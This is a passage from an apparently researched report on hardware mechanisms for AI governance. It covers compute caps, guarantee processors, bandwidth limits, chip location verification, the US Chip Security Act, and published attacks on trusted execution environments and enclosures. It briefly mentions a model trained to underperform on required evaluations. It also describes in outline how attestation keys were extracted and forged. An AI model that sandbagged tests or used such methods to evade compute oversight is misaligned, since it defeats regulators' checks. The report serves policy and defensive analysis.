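A developer could try to evade the cap by stopping just below it, saving the model, and loading it into a "new" run as outside data. Petrie and Aarne proposed that auditors approve such data or that the hardware delay it. With a cap of 10^26 operations and a delay of three months, a developer would need ten runs to reach 10^27 and would spend more than two years waiting between them. The delay would also slow legitimate data that no auditor had approved, so they would let small amounts through and keep a tally.

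A count alone is not enough to enforce rules about what a computation is for. Petrie and Aarne favour a system in which the developer's software declares each operation as it happens and the guarantee processor repeats a random sample of operations to check the declarations. They suggest making the guarantee processor about as powerful as one of the 192 main computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, enough to repeat roughly 0.5% of the work. At that rate, a developer who falsified 1,000 declarations would escape detection with probability (1 − 1/192)^1000, or about 0.5%.

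That is encouraging, but it assumes that the guarantee processor sees the AI chip's real memory. If it had to read that memory through the server's ordinary internal connections, a sophisticated owner might feed it false data. The devices would also have to share the work of analyzing declarations, because a cluster of 100,000 chips, each producing 10 kilobytes per second, would generate a gigabyte of records every second. Hardware alone cannot make required evaluations reliable, since a developer could train a model to do badly on a test. Petrie and colleagues regard making tests robust to this as a very difficult open question.

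### What the extra processor would cost in speed

Ansari notes that the published literature has not addressed the cost of passing all of a chip's traffic through a guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne did make a rough estimate for encryption, which is one part of that cost. An H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes per second with neighbouring GPUs, encryption takes about 75 operations per byte, and the chip can perform 1.98 × 10^15 simple operations per second:

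900 × 10^9 × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10^15) ≈ 0.034

So the encryption would need about 3% as much computing power as the chip has. Encrypting all traffic to the chip's main memory would need about 11%, and encrypting only the slower traffic to the server and the wider network about 0.5%. For comparison, Petrie and Aarne guessed that developers in typical conditions would find a cost increase of 1–2% a significant burden, but that this threshold might be 5% if regulation required the device and 20% if leaders strongly supported it.

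These figures cover the arithmetic but not the time spent waiting for data, which causes most of the slowdown in Nvidia's confidential mode. Dedicated encryption hardware might shorten that wait, but the 3% figure does not predict the total slowdown.

The cost also depends on where the interlock is placed. Petrie and Aarne thought the most promising place was the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the cluster. Data moves more slowly there, and an outside company could make a replacement card without redesigning the GPU. However, the card would handle only the traffic that leaves the server or rack. In one of Nvidia's current racks, 72 GPUs can exchange data without using a network card, so the card would have to read the GPUs' memory to monitor what they were doing.

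### How the rules would change

New rules would arrive as firmware updates, and at least *k* of *n* parties that governments had agreed on would have to sign each update. A small adjustment, such as moving a threshold within an agreed range, could need fewer signatures than replacing the rules completely. An update could also change the list of signers or the number of signatures required for the next update.

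Owners might not install an update they disliked. Petrie and Aarne would deal with this by adding licences to the design. Each licence would specify the oldest firmware version it permits, and a chip running anything older would stop when its current licence ran out. With three-month licences, an owner could put off a new rule for up to three months. Shorter licences would reduce the delay but create more work for everyone.

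Owners may want protection against the rule-makers as well. One option is a permanent minimum, a reduced level of performance that no later update could take away. This level is hard to set because a high minimum would make the rules much less effective, while a very low one would give owners little protection. Any security flaw in the permanent part would also remain unless the owner agreed to repair it.

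### Limits on chip-to-chip bandwidth

Bandwidth limits can work without identifying what a computation is for. Frontier training runs on thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results, so slowing the links between them should make large training runs impractical without affecting small jobs. RAND's version, called Fixed Set, would allow fast communication only within a preauthorised group of chips, or "pod". Ansari describes a related proposal, from a US Bureau of Industry and Security request for comment, to keep traffic outside the pod below one gigabyte per second.

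That would be a drastic cut from the H100's 900 gigabytes per second. If each of a model's 100 billion parameters needs a two-byte update, the updates total 200 gigabytes. Sending them over one link takes about 0.2 seconds at full speed and more than three minutes at the restricted speed. Chips that had to wait that long after every step of training would be idle most of the time.

But in low-communication training, each group of chips works alone for many steps before combining its results with the others'. If the groups exchange updates once every 500 steps, the three-minute wait averages out to 0.4 seconds per step. Ansari reports that startups have already used such methods to train models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents, over ordinary internet connections.

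Ten billion parameters is small by frontier standards, so a bandwidth limit might still slow the largest developers for a while. Ansari found no quantitative analysis of how low the limit would have to be to prevent frontier training while still permitting legitimate scientific computing, and rated limits built into the chip as speculative. A pod of fixed size also becomes more powerful with each new generation of chips, so regulators would have to keep revising the limit.

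### What exists, and how long the rest would take

The most concrete demonstration is still the leased model that the Future of Life Institute and Mithril Security built in 2023. According to *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (Future of Life Institute, 2023), the model ran on the borrower's own machine inside an Intel SGX enclave, which kept the borrower from accessing the weights. The enclave also reported the borrower's computing use to the model's owner, who could shut the model down.

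The developers published the code but said it was not necessarily ready to deploy. It ran on CPUs, which limited its performance, and it still needed countermeasures against certain hardware attacks. Its off-switch is also narrower than the others, because it stops one model and leaves the computer working. This suits a developer leasing out a model, or a country leasing one to an ally, but it wouldn't stop a borrower from training its own model.

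FlexHEG is less advanced. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures a chip's power use from outside at high resolution. Such a device can monitor a chip but lacks the interlock needed to block anything. Public sources do not make clear whether anyone is now building the complete device.

Estimates of how long each design would take vary with how deep in the hardware it goes.

| Design | Could it be added to existing chips? | Estimated time |
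|---|---|---|
| Licensing by firmware | Yes, if the maker signs the update and the owner installs it | 3–6 months to develop; about 12 months to deploy |
| CNAS's hardened security module | No | 18 months to 4 years to develop; about 4 more years to spread |
| Embedded off-switches | No | Years to design and manufacture; longer to replace older chips |
| FlexHEG as an add-on | Yes, for instance by replacing the network card | 2–4 years if integration proves straightforward |
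| FlexHEG built into the chip or its circuit board | No | 3.7–7.9 years to displace older chips at the frontier |

The last estimate is the sum of two others. Petrie and Aarne allowed one to four years to add the hardware to all the leading chip designs, and 2.7 to 3.9 years for the previous generation to stop being useful for frontier development. The estimate counts only from when chip makers begin serious work. On CNAS's figures, a programme that started in December 2026 would reach widespread coverage between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs to be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, which will almost certainly not happen.

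Money is a smaller obstacle. Petrie and Aarne estimated that an outside research programme for a tamper-evident flexHEG would cost $10 million to $100 million, which is very little compared with the cost of a frontier data centre. The separate tasks in their plan add up to roughly 40 to 90 person-years, not counting integration. Cooperation is harder to get, because data-centre operators would have to fit the new parts and chip designers would have to share details of how their products work.

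CNAS proposed starting with firmware measures on chips bound for places with a high risk of smuggling, then strengthening the hardware in later generations. Petrie made a similar case, noting that regulators could keep the same licences and approval process when better hardware arrived. But the first version would depend entirely on the physical security of chips already on sale, and CNAS warned that chipmakers do not typically design them to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

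## Can a chip be made to show where it is, and will the law require it?

Location verification establishes only where a chip is. It takes much less engineering than licences and off-switches, which would control whether a chip works, and it is the mechanism closest to becoming a legal requirement. Its immediate purpose is to catch smugglers. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries, but officials cannot reliably track where a chip goes after its first sale. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia over six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company. In September, C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, described still-active routes into China through universities and South-East Asian middlemen.

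### How a round trip limits the distance

GPS works poorly in data centres because satellite signals may not reach a chip indoors and the chip's owner can fake them. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, Brass and Aarne's report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites a GPS attack that cost researchers about $200. Internet addresses are also unreliable, since an owner can route traffic through another country. Brass and Aarne therefore preferred to measure the delay in a chip's replies. No message can travel faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be.

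The method needs a chip with its own private key and a landmark, which is a secure server in a known place:

1. The landmark sends the chip a nonce and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the nonce and sends back the signature.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature against the public key on record for that chip.
4. The landmark converts the time into a maximum distance.

If the round trip takes time *t* and *c* is the speed of light, the chip's distance *d* from the landmark satisfies

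*d* ≤ *ct* / 2

If a reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 300,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,500 km from the landmark. We divide by 2 because the message travels both ways. The chip could be much closer, since internet traffic takes detours and the chip needs time to sign its reply. These delays only make the circle around the landmark larger, so the chip is still inside it. With several landmarks, the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

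An export regulator only needs to place a chip within a circle that excludes forbidden territory, not find its exact position. How hard that is depends on the geography. Qingdao in China is about 600 km from Seoul, so a landmark in Seoul could rule out Qingdao if the chip replied in under 4 milliseconds. Kaliningrad, a Russian exclave, is only about 100 km from Gdansk in Poland. To rule it out, a landmark in Gdansk would need a reply in under 0.7 milliseconds, including the time the chip spends signing.

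Real networks are often too slow to meet such targets. Light in optical fibre travels at only about 200,000 km/s, and cables rarely run straight. Brass and Aarne traced a message from Moscow to New York that travelled 11,050 km, although the cities are about 7,500 km apart. After some experiments with real delay data, they thought chips near enough to pass the strict speed-of-light test might fail it more than half the time.

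A regulator could assume the speed of light in fibre instead, which would reduce the limit for a 10-millisecond reply to 1,000 km. But an owner with a radio link could then be up to 1.5 times as far away as calculated. Calibrating the test to ordinary internet traffic creates a similar weakness, because an owner with private "dark" fibre can avoid the usual congestion and appear closer than it is. The regulator therefore has to balance false alarms against security.

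### Relays, stolen keys and remote users

A smuggler can't defeat the strict test by putting a relay beside the landmark and passing each challenge to a chip in another country. The relay doesn't have the private key, so the challenge still has to travel to the chip and back, and the measured time includes that trip. If the owner delays replies on purpose, the circle only gets larger. Deliberate delay is more of a problem for software that estimates a chip's most likely position, because an owner who slows some replies more than others can shift the estimate.

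A stolen key defeats the test, because anyone who extracts it can load it onto an ordinary computer next to the landmark, which will then answer promptly for a chip thousands of kilometres away. The timing shows only that a device with the key is nearby. Location checks therefore depend on the same kind of protected key as remote attestation. *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, by ASF and GeoComply, likewise requires a unique key that nobody can extract from the chip. GeoComply has a commercial interest because it sells location checks.

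Even a correct location doesn't show who is using the chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* notes that a GPU in Singapore could be serving an American company's customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. This is a serious gap in export enforcement, since renting a chip abroad is easier than smuggling one. Separate checks on customers are therefore needed, and IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* lists them among measures that could be in place in about a year.

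Location data would also be of limited use for a treaty on AI training. Brass and Aarne suggested that officials could look for large groups of chips in one area, a possible sign of a training run, but thought this would be impractical if the error exceeded several kilometres. The best published methods have a median error below 10 km only when landmark coverage is excellent.

### What the checks would be worth

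The holder of a smuggled chip can keep it from responding to location queries. Brass and Aarne therefore described location verification as a way for owners to make claims that others can check, and said it would not allow invasive monitoring without the owner's cooperation. Honest owners would show that their chips are where they should be, and regulators would investigate the rest.

How well this works depends on how many legitimate chips also fail to respond. Suppose a country has exported a million chips and smugglers have taken 1% of them. None of the 10,000 smuggled chips respond, and neither do 5% of the other 990,000, because they are broken, in storage or offline. The regulator has 59,500 suspect chips, of which about one in six is smuggled. If half the legitimate chips failed to respond, as they might under the strict speed-of-light test, the share would fall to about one in 50.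 Regulators could do better by looking at groups of chips, since a buyer whose whole shipment stops responding would stand out.

Brass and Aarne estimated that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The more recent *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), called the cost "feasible but non-trivial". But CSET proposed a different system, with inspectors to follow up suspicious results and a separate organisation to run the servers, and staff are likely to cost much more than the software.

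CSET compared the available methods on accuracy, security, repeatability, and whether a regulator can verify the result. It found timed signals and physical inspections the most feasible. It judged timed signals more robust than other electronic ways of locating a chip, inventory software, video inspections, or having owners mail in chips for inspection. It also judged them more cost-effective than physical inspections and easier to scale to more chips.

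CSET cautiously favoured location checks. It thought they would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but had significant shortcomings that were getting too little attention. It recommended letting companies try different methods before the government chose one. It also wanted a single body to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales, and an independent organisation to run the landmarks.

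### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 8 May 2025. A week later, eight House members from both parties introduced their own version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The House bill gave the Department of Commerce 180 days to require location verification on every advanced chip before export.

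Its sponsors have since loosened the requirement and extended its deadline. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), from July, listed inspections and company statements as alternatives to location signals. In August, an amendment filed in the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) extended the deadline to one year. In June 2026, Representative Bill Huizenga offered the bill as an amendment to the annual defence bill. That version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), differed substantially from the original.

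| | May 2025 House bill | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | Location verification | Any approved mechanism that reliably verifies whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination |
| Deadline | 180 days | One year, with a report after 210 days and draft rules after 270 |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| What happens after the study | Commerce must require the mechanisms it finds appropriate, within two years | Commerce may require them, within two years |

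The 2025 bill also directed Commerce to study two more ambitious ideas, verifying what a chip is computing and changing how a chip works if someone has obtained it illegally. The June 2026 text mentions neither. It also states that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofence (a lock that stops a chip working outside a permitted area), or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. It applies only to exported data-centre products. The bill is the closest thing to a legal mandate for hardware governance, but it covers monitoring rather than enforcement on the chip.

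The June text explicitly lists three mechanisms and lets Commerce approve others.

| Mechanism | What happens | Does the chip need secure hardware? |
|---|---|---|
| On-site audits | Someone checks the chips at the approved site | No |
| Company attestations | A US-based company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, states that it can account for all its chips | No |
| Location signals | A landmark times the chip's signed reply | Yes: a key the owner cannot extract, and firmware that protects it |
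| Other mechanisms | Commerce decides | Depends on the mechanism |

A company attestation is a statement by people about the chips they hold, and is unrelated to remote attestation. Commerce could therefore comply with the law without using any chip's security functions. If it chose location signals, the ban on mandating physical changes would limit the scheme to the keys and firmware that chipmakers already provide.

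American officials already track some chip shipments with devices separate from the chips. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites a Reuters report that they had secretly put trackers in selected shipments they considered at high risk of diversion to China. This method doesn't require the buyer's cooperation, but it covers only the shipments officials choose, and a buyer who finds the tracker can remove it.

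Options that don't rely on secure hardware, such as audits, also have weaknesses. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post whose author disclaims legal expertise, rightly objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits when they should be random or at very short notice. Rehman worries that owners could move incriminating items away before an audit. In a smuggling case, an owner with advance warning could also borrow chips to replace those it had sold.

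Some wording changes also give Commerce more freedom to do little. The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which Rehman quotes, required protection "to the maximum extent practicable". The June version requires it only as far as it is consistent with Commerce's own recommendations. The March version also required the final rule to make companies report when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, but under the June version the rule "may" include that duty. This matters a great deal for location signals, because a missing reply is the main evidence of smuggling and officials can't use it if they never hear about it.

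Commerce could also waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and if other export powers had failed to deal with competition from foreign chips. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

### The dispute over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". It has also described the features as "complex, costly, and unproven", according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. GeoComply and other companies have signed a letter backing the bill.

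The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies that prototypes already run on H100s and that Nvidia itself has called software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop". It adds that the industry's demand for testing at a global scale is circular, since nobody can test a system at that scale without deploying it. Supporters have also pointed to Google, which tracks the location of the AI chips in its own data centres, according to two sources in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. But Google owns those chips and wants accurate locations, so its experience shows little about whether tracking would work on an owner who is trying to cheat.

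Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsors the House bill, described Nvidia's view more directly to MIT Technology Review in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company's reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster also said that Nvidia never put this in writing, and the company did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation. Foster is on one side of a political argument, but Nvidia's own products make his account fairly plausible.

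In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country chips were in, but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). The service was still optional in May 2026, when Dorsey argued for a legal standard in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026).

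Nvidia has since made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reported on 1 December that non-American "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, would have to use it. The tool would verify the identity and location of their Nvidia products for audits by the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security.

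After this announcement, it is hard to argue that location checks are infeasible for cooperative customers. The announcement doesn't show that they would work against a smuggler with physical access to a chip and a strong reason to extract its key. Nvidia is also in charge of a tool that checks its own customers, and CSET recommended an independent operator because of this kind of conflict of interest.

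Critics also worry about security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that built-in location checks would give attackers a new way into the systems that use the chips. Any new function that answers outside messages carries some risk, but a short signed reply adds much less than a remote off-switch would. The June text also does not direct Commerce to require anything that would meaningfully weaken a chip's cybersecurity. Foreign buyers may be harder to reassure, especially in China, where officials already suspect that Nvidia's chips contain back doors.

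### Where the bill stands

The Chip Security Act has advanced as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that Senate leaders planned to include the act in the bill, along with two others aimed at China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment. China's government denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

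*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last necessary approval on 3 December by agreeing to attach the three bills. Five days later the House released its text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll, cites the South China Morning Post and Bloomberg and says that the negotiated proposal contains the Chip Security Act. The Senate released a version on the same day as the House, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) noted that the two still differed.

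As of 9 December 2026, the bill was not law. The House Rules Committee was due to consider the text that day, before final votes in both chambers, and Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the export controls within days. Negotiators may have changed the June wording. If the deadlines stay the same and the president signs the bill in December, Commerce will have to report on possible mechanisms by about July 2027 and impose the first requirements by December 2027. Stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until the end of 2030, if Commerce requires them at all.

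Foster plans to introduce a bill in the new year that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, with a check on the licence before the chip could connect. The bill would bring back the kind of control over a chip's operation that the June amendment avoids.

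## Does secure hardware hold when its owner attacks it?

Location signals, licences and remote attestation depend on secrets that a chip's owner can't extract and checks that the owner can't skip. Chipmakers built the protections in commercial TEEs to guard against a dishonest administrator who controls all the software on a server but doesn't open the case. In AI governance, the opponent may own the server and take it apart in a laboratory.

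Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) explain in *AMD SEV-SNP* that AMD's design lets customers distrust whoever runs the hypervisor but assumes that whoever hosts the machine won't attack the hardware. In a cloud, the same company usually does both. The assumption is reasonable for cloud customers, since a provider gains little by rewiring its own servers and could lose its business if anyone found out. A developer hiding a training run, however, has much more to gain from tampering with its hardware.

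Researchers who design attestation for AI sometimes make the same assumption. *PAL*M* (2026), a scheme for proving properties of large generative models, treats the H100 as trusted. It excludes physical swapping of GPUs and attacks on the memory wiring, which would probably be an arms inspector's first two concerns.

### The record before 2025

The best-known early attacks on Intel's SGX worked through software. Foreshadow (2018) read protected memory by exploiting the way processors guess ahead at their next instructions. Plundervolt (2019) used software to lower the voltage until the processor made errors inside the enclave. SGAxe (2020) extracted keys that sign attestation reports. Intel could respond to all three by updating the processor's microcode (its internal code) and replacing keys that attackers might have stolen. Ansari takes this history as a warning that enclaves are hard to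 make robust in practice.

Secure hardware other than SGX has also had flaws. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). Outsiders have also found ways around secure boot in products from Apple, Nvidia and SpaceX. Some products have become more secure. Breaking into an iPhone's boot process was common in the early 2010s, but the publicly known methods now work only on phones that haven't been updated for several years.

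Physical attacks seemed much more expensive. Earlier research had estimated that equipment for tapping the memory bus, the wiring that carries data between a processor and its memory modules, cost about $170,000. Companies that used TEEs could argue that such attacks needed a carefully controlled laboratory.

### Three attacks on the memory bus

That argument failed in 2025, when two academic teams showed that they could defeat server TEEs with an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its socket. The interposers cost $50 to $1,000, according to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025). In WireTap, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue observed the memory traffic. In Battering RAM, researchers at KU Leuven and Birmingham altered it so that two memory addresses led to the same physical location. According to Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), both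 attacks were specific to an older generation of its server processors, which used DDR4 memory.

The WireTap researchers then extended their method to DDR5, the newer type of server memory. The resulting attack, TEE.fail, affects Intel's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors, its Xeon 6 line, and AMD's Zen 5 server chips.

All three attacks exploit the same weakness. The processor encrypts what it writes to memory, but the encryption is deterministic. If *k* is the key, *a* the address and *x* the data, the memory module stores

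*C* = *E*(*k*, *a*, *x*)

and the same data at the same address always produces the same *C*. Someone who records the traffic can't simply decrypt it, but can see when a value repeats, and with enough control over the machine the repeats can give away a secret. Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers also mixed in a value that changed with every write, so repeats looked different. Intel gave up that protection when it moved SGX to servers and raised the amount of memory it could protect from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

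### What TEE.fail achieved

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on secure hardware using equipment built for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system's kernel. An owner already has both, while an outside hacker would struggle to get them. The attack takes about three minutes, according to *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025).

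The most damaging result concerned Intel's attestation. For attestation, SGX and TDX both rely on one small Intel-signed program, which holds a certification key for each machine. Chuang and colleagues extracted that key from a machine with the status "UpToDate", Intel's highest level of trust. With the key, they could sign any SGX or TDX report without running a TEE. The forged report could pass a verifier's checks of the signature, certificates, nonce and firmware version.

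They then defeated Nvidia's GPU attestation without breaking the chip. They took a genuine confidential-computing attestation from a GPU in another computer and presented it as their own, backed by a forged CPU report. This let them pass Nvidia's attestation while running GPU workloads without any protection. The attack works because Nvidia's system relies on the CPU to show what the GPU is doing. A developer could use the same method to make it look as if its H100s were running an approved program while they trained something else.

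AMD's chips fared somewhat better. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) names SGX and TDX as the TEEs from which an attacker can extract the report-signing key, because they keep it in main memory. On AMD's Zen 5, Chuang and colleagues instead stole signing keys belonging to software inside a protected virtual machine. They succeeded despite a recent AMD feature that hides the encrypted memory from the hypervisor, because they tapped the wires instead of going through the hypervisor. This weaker result could still be enough to cheat an inspector, because once the virtual machine has passed a genuine attestation, someone who steals the key to its connection can answer in its name.

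They also attacked Secret, a blockchain system with a market value of $57 million. All of its validating computers shared one master key, so breaking into a single enclave exposed the whole network's confidential data. FlexHEG's proposed cluster encryption has a milder form of this problem. Each device would share its session key with every device it sends data to, and Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that an attacker who compromised one device could read or fake transmissions from its partners.

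### The vendors' reply, and the fixes since

AMD and Intel both said that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that the company "does not plan to provide mitigations". Intel said that TEE.fail did not change its earlier statement on such attacks, and has indicated that a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption.

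The vendors' documents had excluded physical attacks before TEE.fail came out, so their position was consistent. The practical advice for cloud customers is to choose a provider they trust, but a treaty inspector can't follow it, because the inspector is there to determine whether the operator can be trusted.

In September 2026, Sakurai, of the Japanese company Acompany, still thought it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix. AMD has blocked an earlier attack called BadRAM. Its current firmware checks at start-up whether two addresses lead to the same memory, and attestation reports now record that the check took place. However, this check does not stop a device that only reads memory traffic.

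Companies have mostly turned to proving who holds the machine. In Sakurai's scheme, an organisation such as a cloud provider signs a certificate containing the unique number of each processor it manages. The verifier compares this number with the one in the attestation report, which adds about five milliseconds. Intel has proposed a similar system for its own processors, and AMD lets registered cloud providers sign reports with a key tied to the provider. Someone who stole the signing key from a server at home would still fail the check, because no provider's certificate would include that server's processor.

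All of these schemes assume that the organisation guards its machines honestly, and Sakurai excludes attackers who can reach them. A developer certifying its own data centre would therefore prove nothing to a regulator. The approach could help if somebody else controlled access to the building and did the certifying, such as a neutral operator or a joint inspectorate.

A list of processors also makes forgery more laborious. A verifier with a complete list would notice if thousands of servers reported under one processor's identity, so a cheating owner would need to extract a key from each server. If each server took an hour, including opening it and fitting the interposer, a developer with 12,500 eight-GPU servers would need about six person-years. A frontier developer could easily staff this, though it would have to keep the people involved quiet.

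### Stealing the root secret without opening the case

In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) showed in May that an attacker could extract the root secret from some AMD chips using only software. The attack works on Milan, the first generation of AMD server processors with SEV-SNP, and defeats the safeguard that ties each signing key to a firmware version.

AMD derives the keys from a chain of hashes. Within each layer of firmware, if *s*(*v*) is the secret for version *v* and *H* is the hash function, then

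*s*(*v* − 1) = *H*(*s*(*v*))

Anyone with the secret for one version can compute the secrets for older versions, but can't feasibly reverse the hash to get newer ones. A hacker who breaks into old firmware should therefore not learn any secret that would let them impersonate an up-to-date chip. But anyone with the root secret, which is at the top of the chain, can compute the secret for every version.

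Shen and Qin first got AMD's security processor to run their own code, using a flaw that AMD had briefly acknowledged in 2021. They then found that AMD had protected the fuses holding the root secret against reading but not properly against writing, and used this gap to recover the secret. With the secret, an attacker can make the chip appear fully updated whatever firmware it runs. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan processors, and verifiers can refuse reports from that generation. But the attacker does not have to open the case, so a seal on the outside would still be intact.

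### Enclosures that notice an intruder

The most direct defence against TEE.fail is an enclosure that keeps an attacker from reaching the memory modules, because the interposer can't be fitted without access to them. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have their memory inside the same package as the processor, so there is no socket to tap. The server's CPU is more exposed, so the enclosure would have to cover the whole server, or at least the CPU and its memory as well as the GPU.

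Secure enclosures have protected bank and government cryptography for decades. A typical one has a fine conductive mesh in its walls and sensors that measure the mesh's resistance or capacitance, which changes if someone drills or cuts into it. Other designs send radio waves through the inside of the case and detect changes in how they reflect. Additional sensors can detect lasers, radiation, unusual temperatures and disturbances in the power supply. A well-timed voltage disturbance can make an unprotected chip accept firmware with an invalid signature, which would let an owner replace the firmware that checks licences.

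What should happen after an alarm depends on what the enclosure protects. To keep a thief from stealing a model, it is enough to erase the keys that decrypt it. To keep an owner from using the chip in breach of a rule, the device must disable the chip before the owner can disconnect the part that enforces the rule. Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to do this:

- A capacitor could send a damaging surge through the chip. This could be added to existing hardware.
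- Thousands of antifuses, tiny links that a high voltage connects permanently, could scramble the chip's internal settings. The chip's designer would have to build them in.
- A film of nanothermite, a material that burns very hot, could destroy the circuits. This is the most experimental option.

The sensors need a battery so that an attacker can't disable them by unplugging the machine before tampering with it. The battery has to last through shipping and storage. If false alarms caused one in a thousand chips to destroy itself each year, an owner of 100,000 H100s would lose $3 million a year, at $30,000 per chip.

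A physically unclonable function (PUF) needs no battery. The device measures tiny manufacturing variations in its enclosure and derives a secret key from them. Cutting the enclosure changes the measurements, so the key no longer exists and anything encrypted with it is lost. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish this from the more common PUFs based on memory cells, which give a chip an identity but don't protect the rest of the chip.

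PUFs are less convincing as a way to disable a chip. The encrypted data would have to be something the chip can't work without, such as its firmware, and an attacker who got one unencrypted copy could use it on every chip of that type. One disloyal employee at the manufacturer could leak it. Deriving the key may also take seconds, whereas active sensors can respond in milliseconds. The best designs would therefore probably use a PUF while the power is off and sensors while it is on.

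### Fitting a case around an AI server

AI chips are hard to seal in an enclosure because air or liquid has to carry out their heat, which can reach 1,200 watts for an Nvidia B200. Air could pass through a metal foam that blocks any straight path for a tool. Liquid could circulate in a closed loop inside the enclosure and transfer its heat to a second loop outside.

Larger enclosures are easier to fit to existing equipment. One that matches the standard dimensions of a server tray or rack would not require a new chip design, and at the extreme the enclosure could be a guarded data centre. But larger enclosures are harder to keep shut because they contain more parts that can fail. If each GPU has a 5% chance of failing in a year, a sealed rack of 72 has about a 2.5% chance (0.95^72) of getting through the year without a failure. Operators would have to include spare GPUs or let inspectors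 watch repairs. A single breach would also give the attacker access to every chip in the rack.

Nobody outside government knows how well such a case would withstand a state. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in 2025, four devices on sale, from IBM and Private Machines, held the top rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for cryptographic modules. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, though researchers had broken an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne still thought states could probably defeat the best current enclosures. O'Gara and colleagues add that researchers developed many of these methods for smart cards and other low-power devices, and have not yet tested them extensively on high-performance AI chips. Some of the attacker's tools, such as electron microscopes and focused ion beams, are also getting cheaper.

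Ansari has a related doubt about Petrie's embedded off-switches, which is that a budget of 40,000 transistors per security block seems tight once designers add defences against voltage disturbances and against attackers who infer secrets from power use, as makers of smart cards and payment terminals have to. An enclosure lets the designer concentrate all the defences on one boundary, but the owner then has only that boundary to defeat.

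### Problems a better case would not solve

Baker and colleagues list six challenges to confidence in the security features of AI chips, drawing partly on 18 interviews with experts. A good enclosure would address only some of them.

| Challenge | What lies behind it | Would a tamper-proof case help? |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed track record | Individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly beaten leading companies | Against physical attacks only |
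| Poor security practices | Companies rarely ask top outside laboratories to attack their chips, and Nvidia's GPUs lack a dedicated security module | No |
| Trade-offs with performance | Stronger security can slow a chip or delay its release | No, and cooling adds another trade-off |
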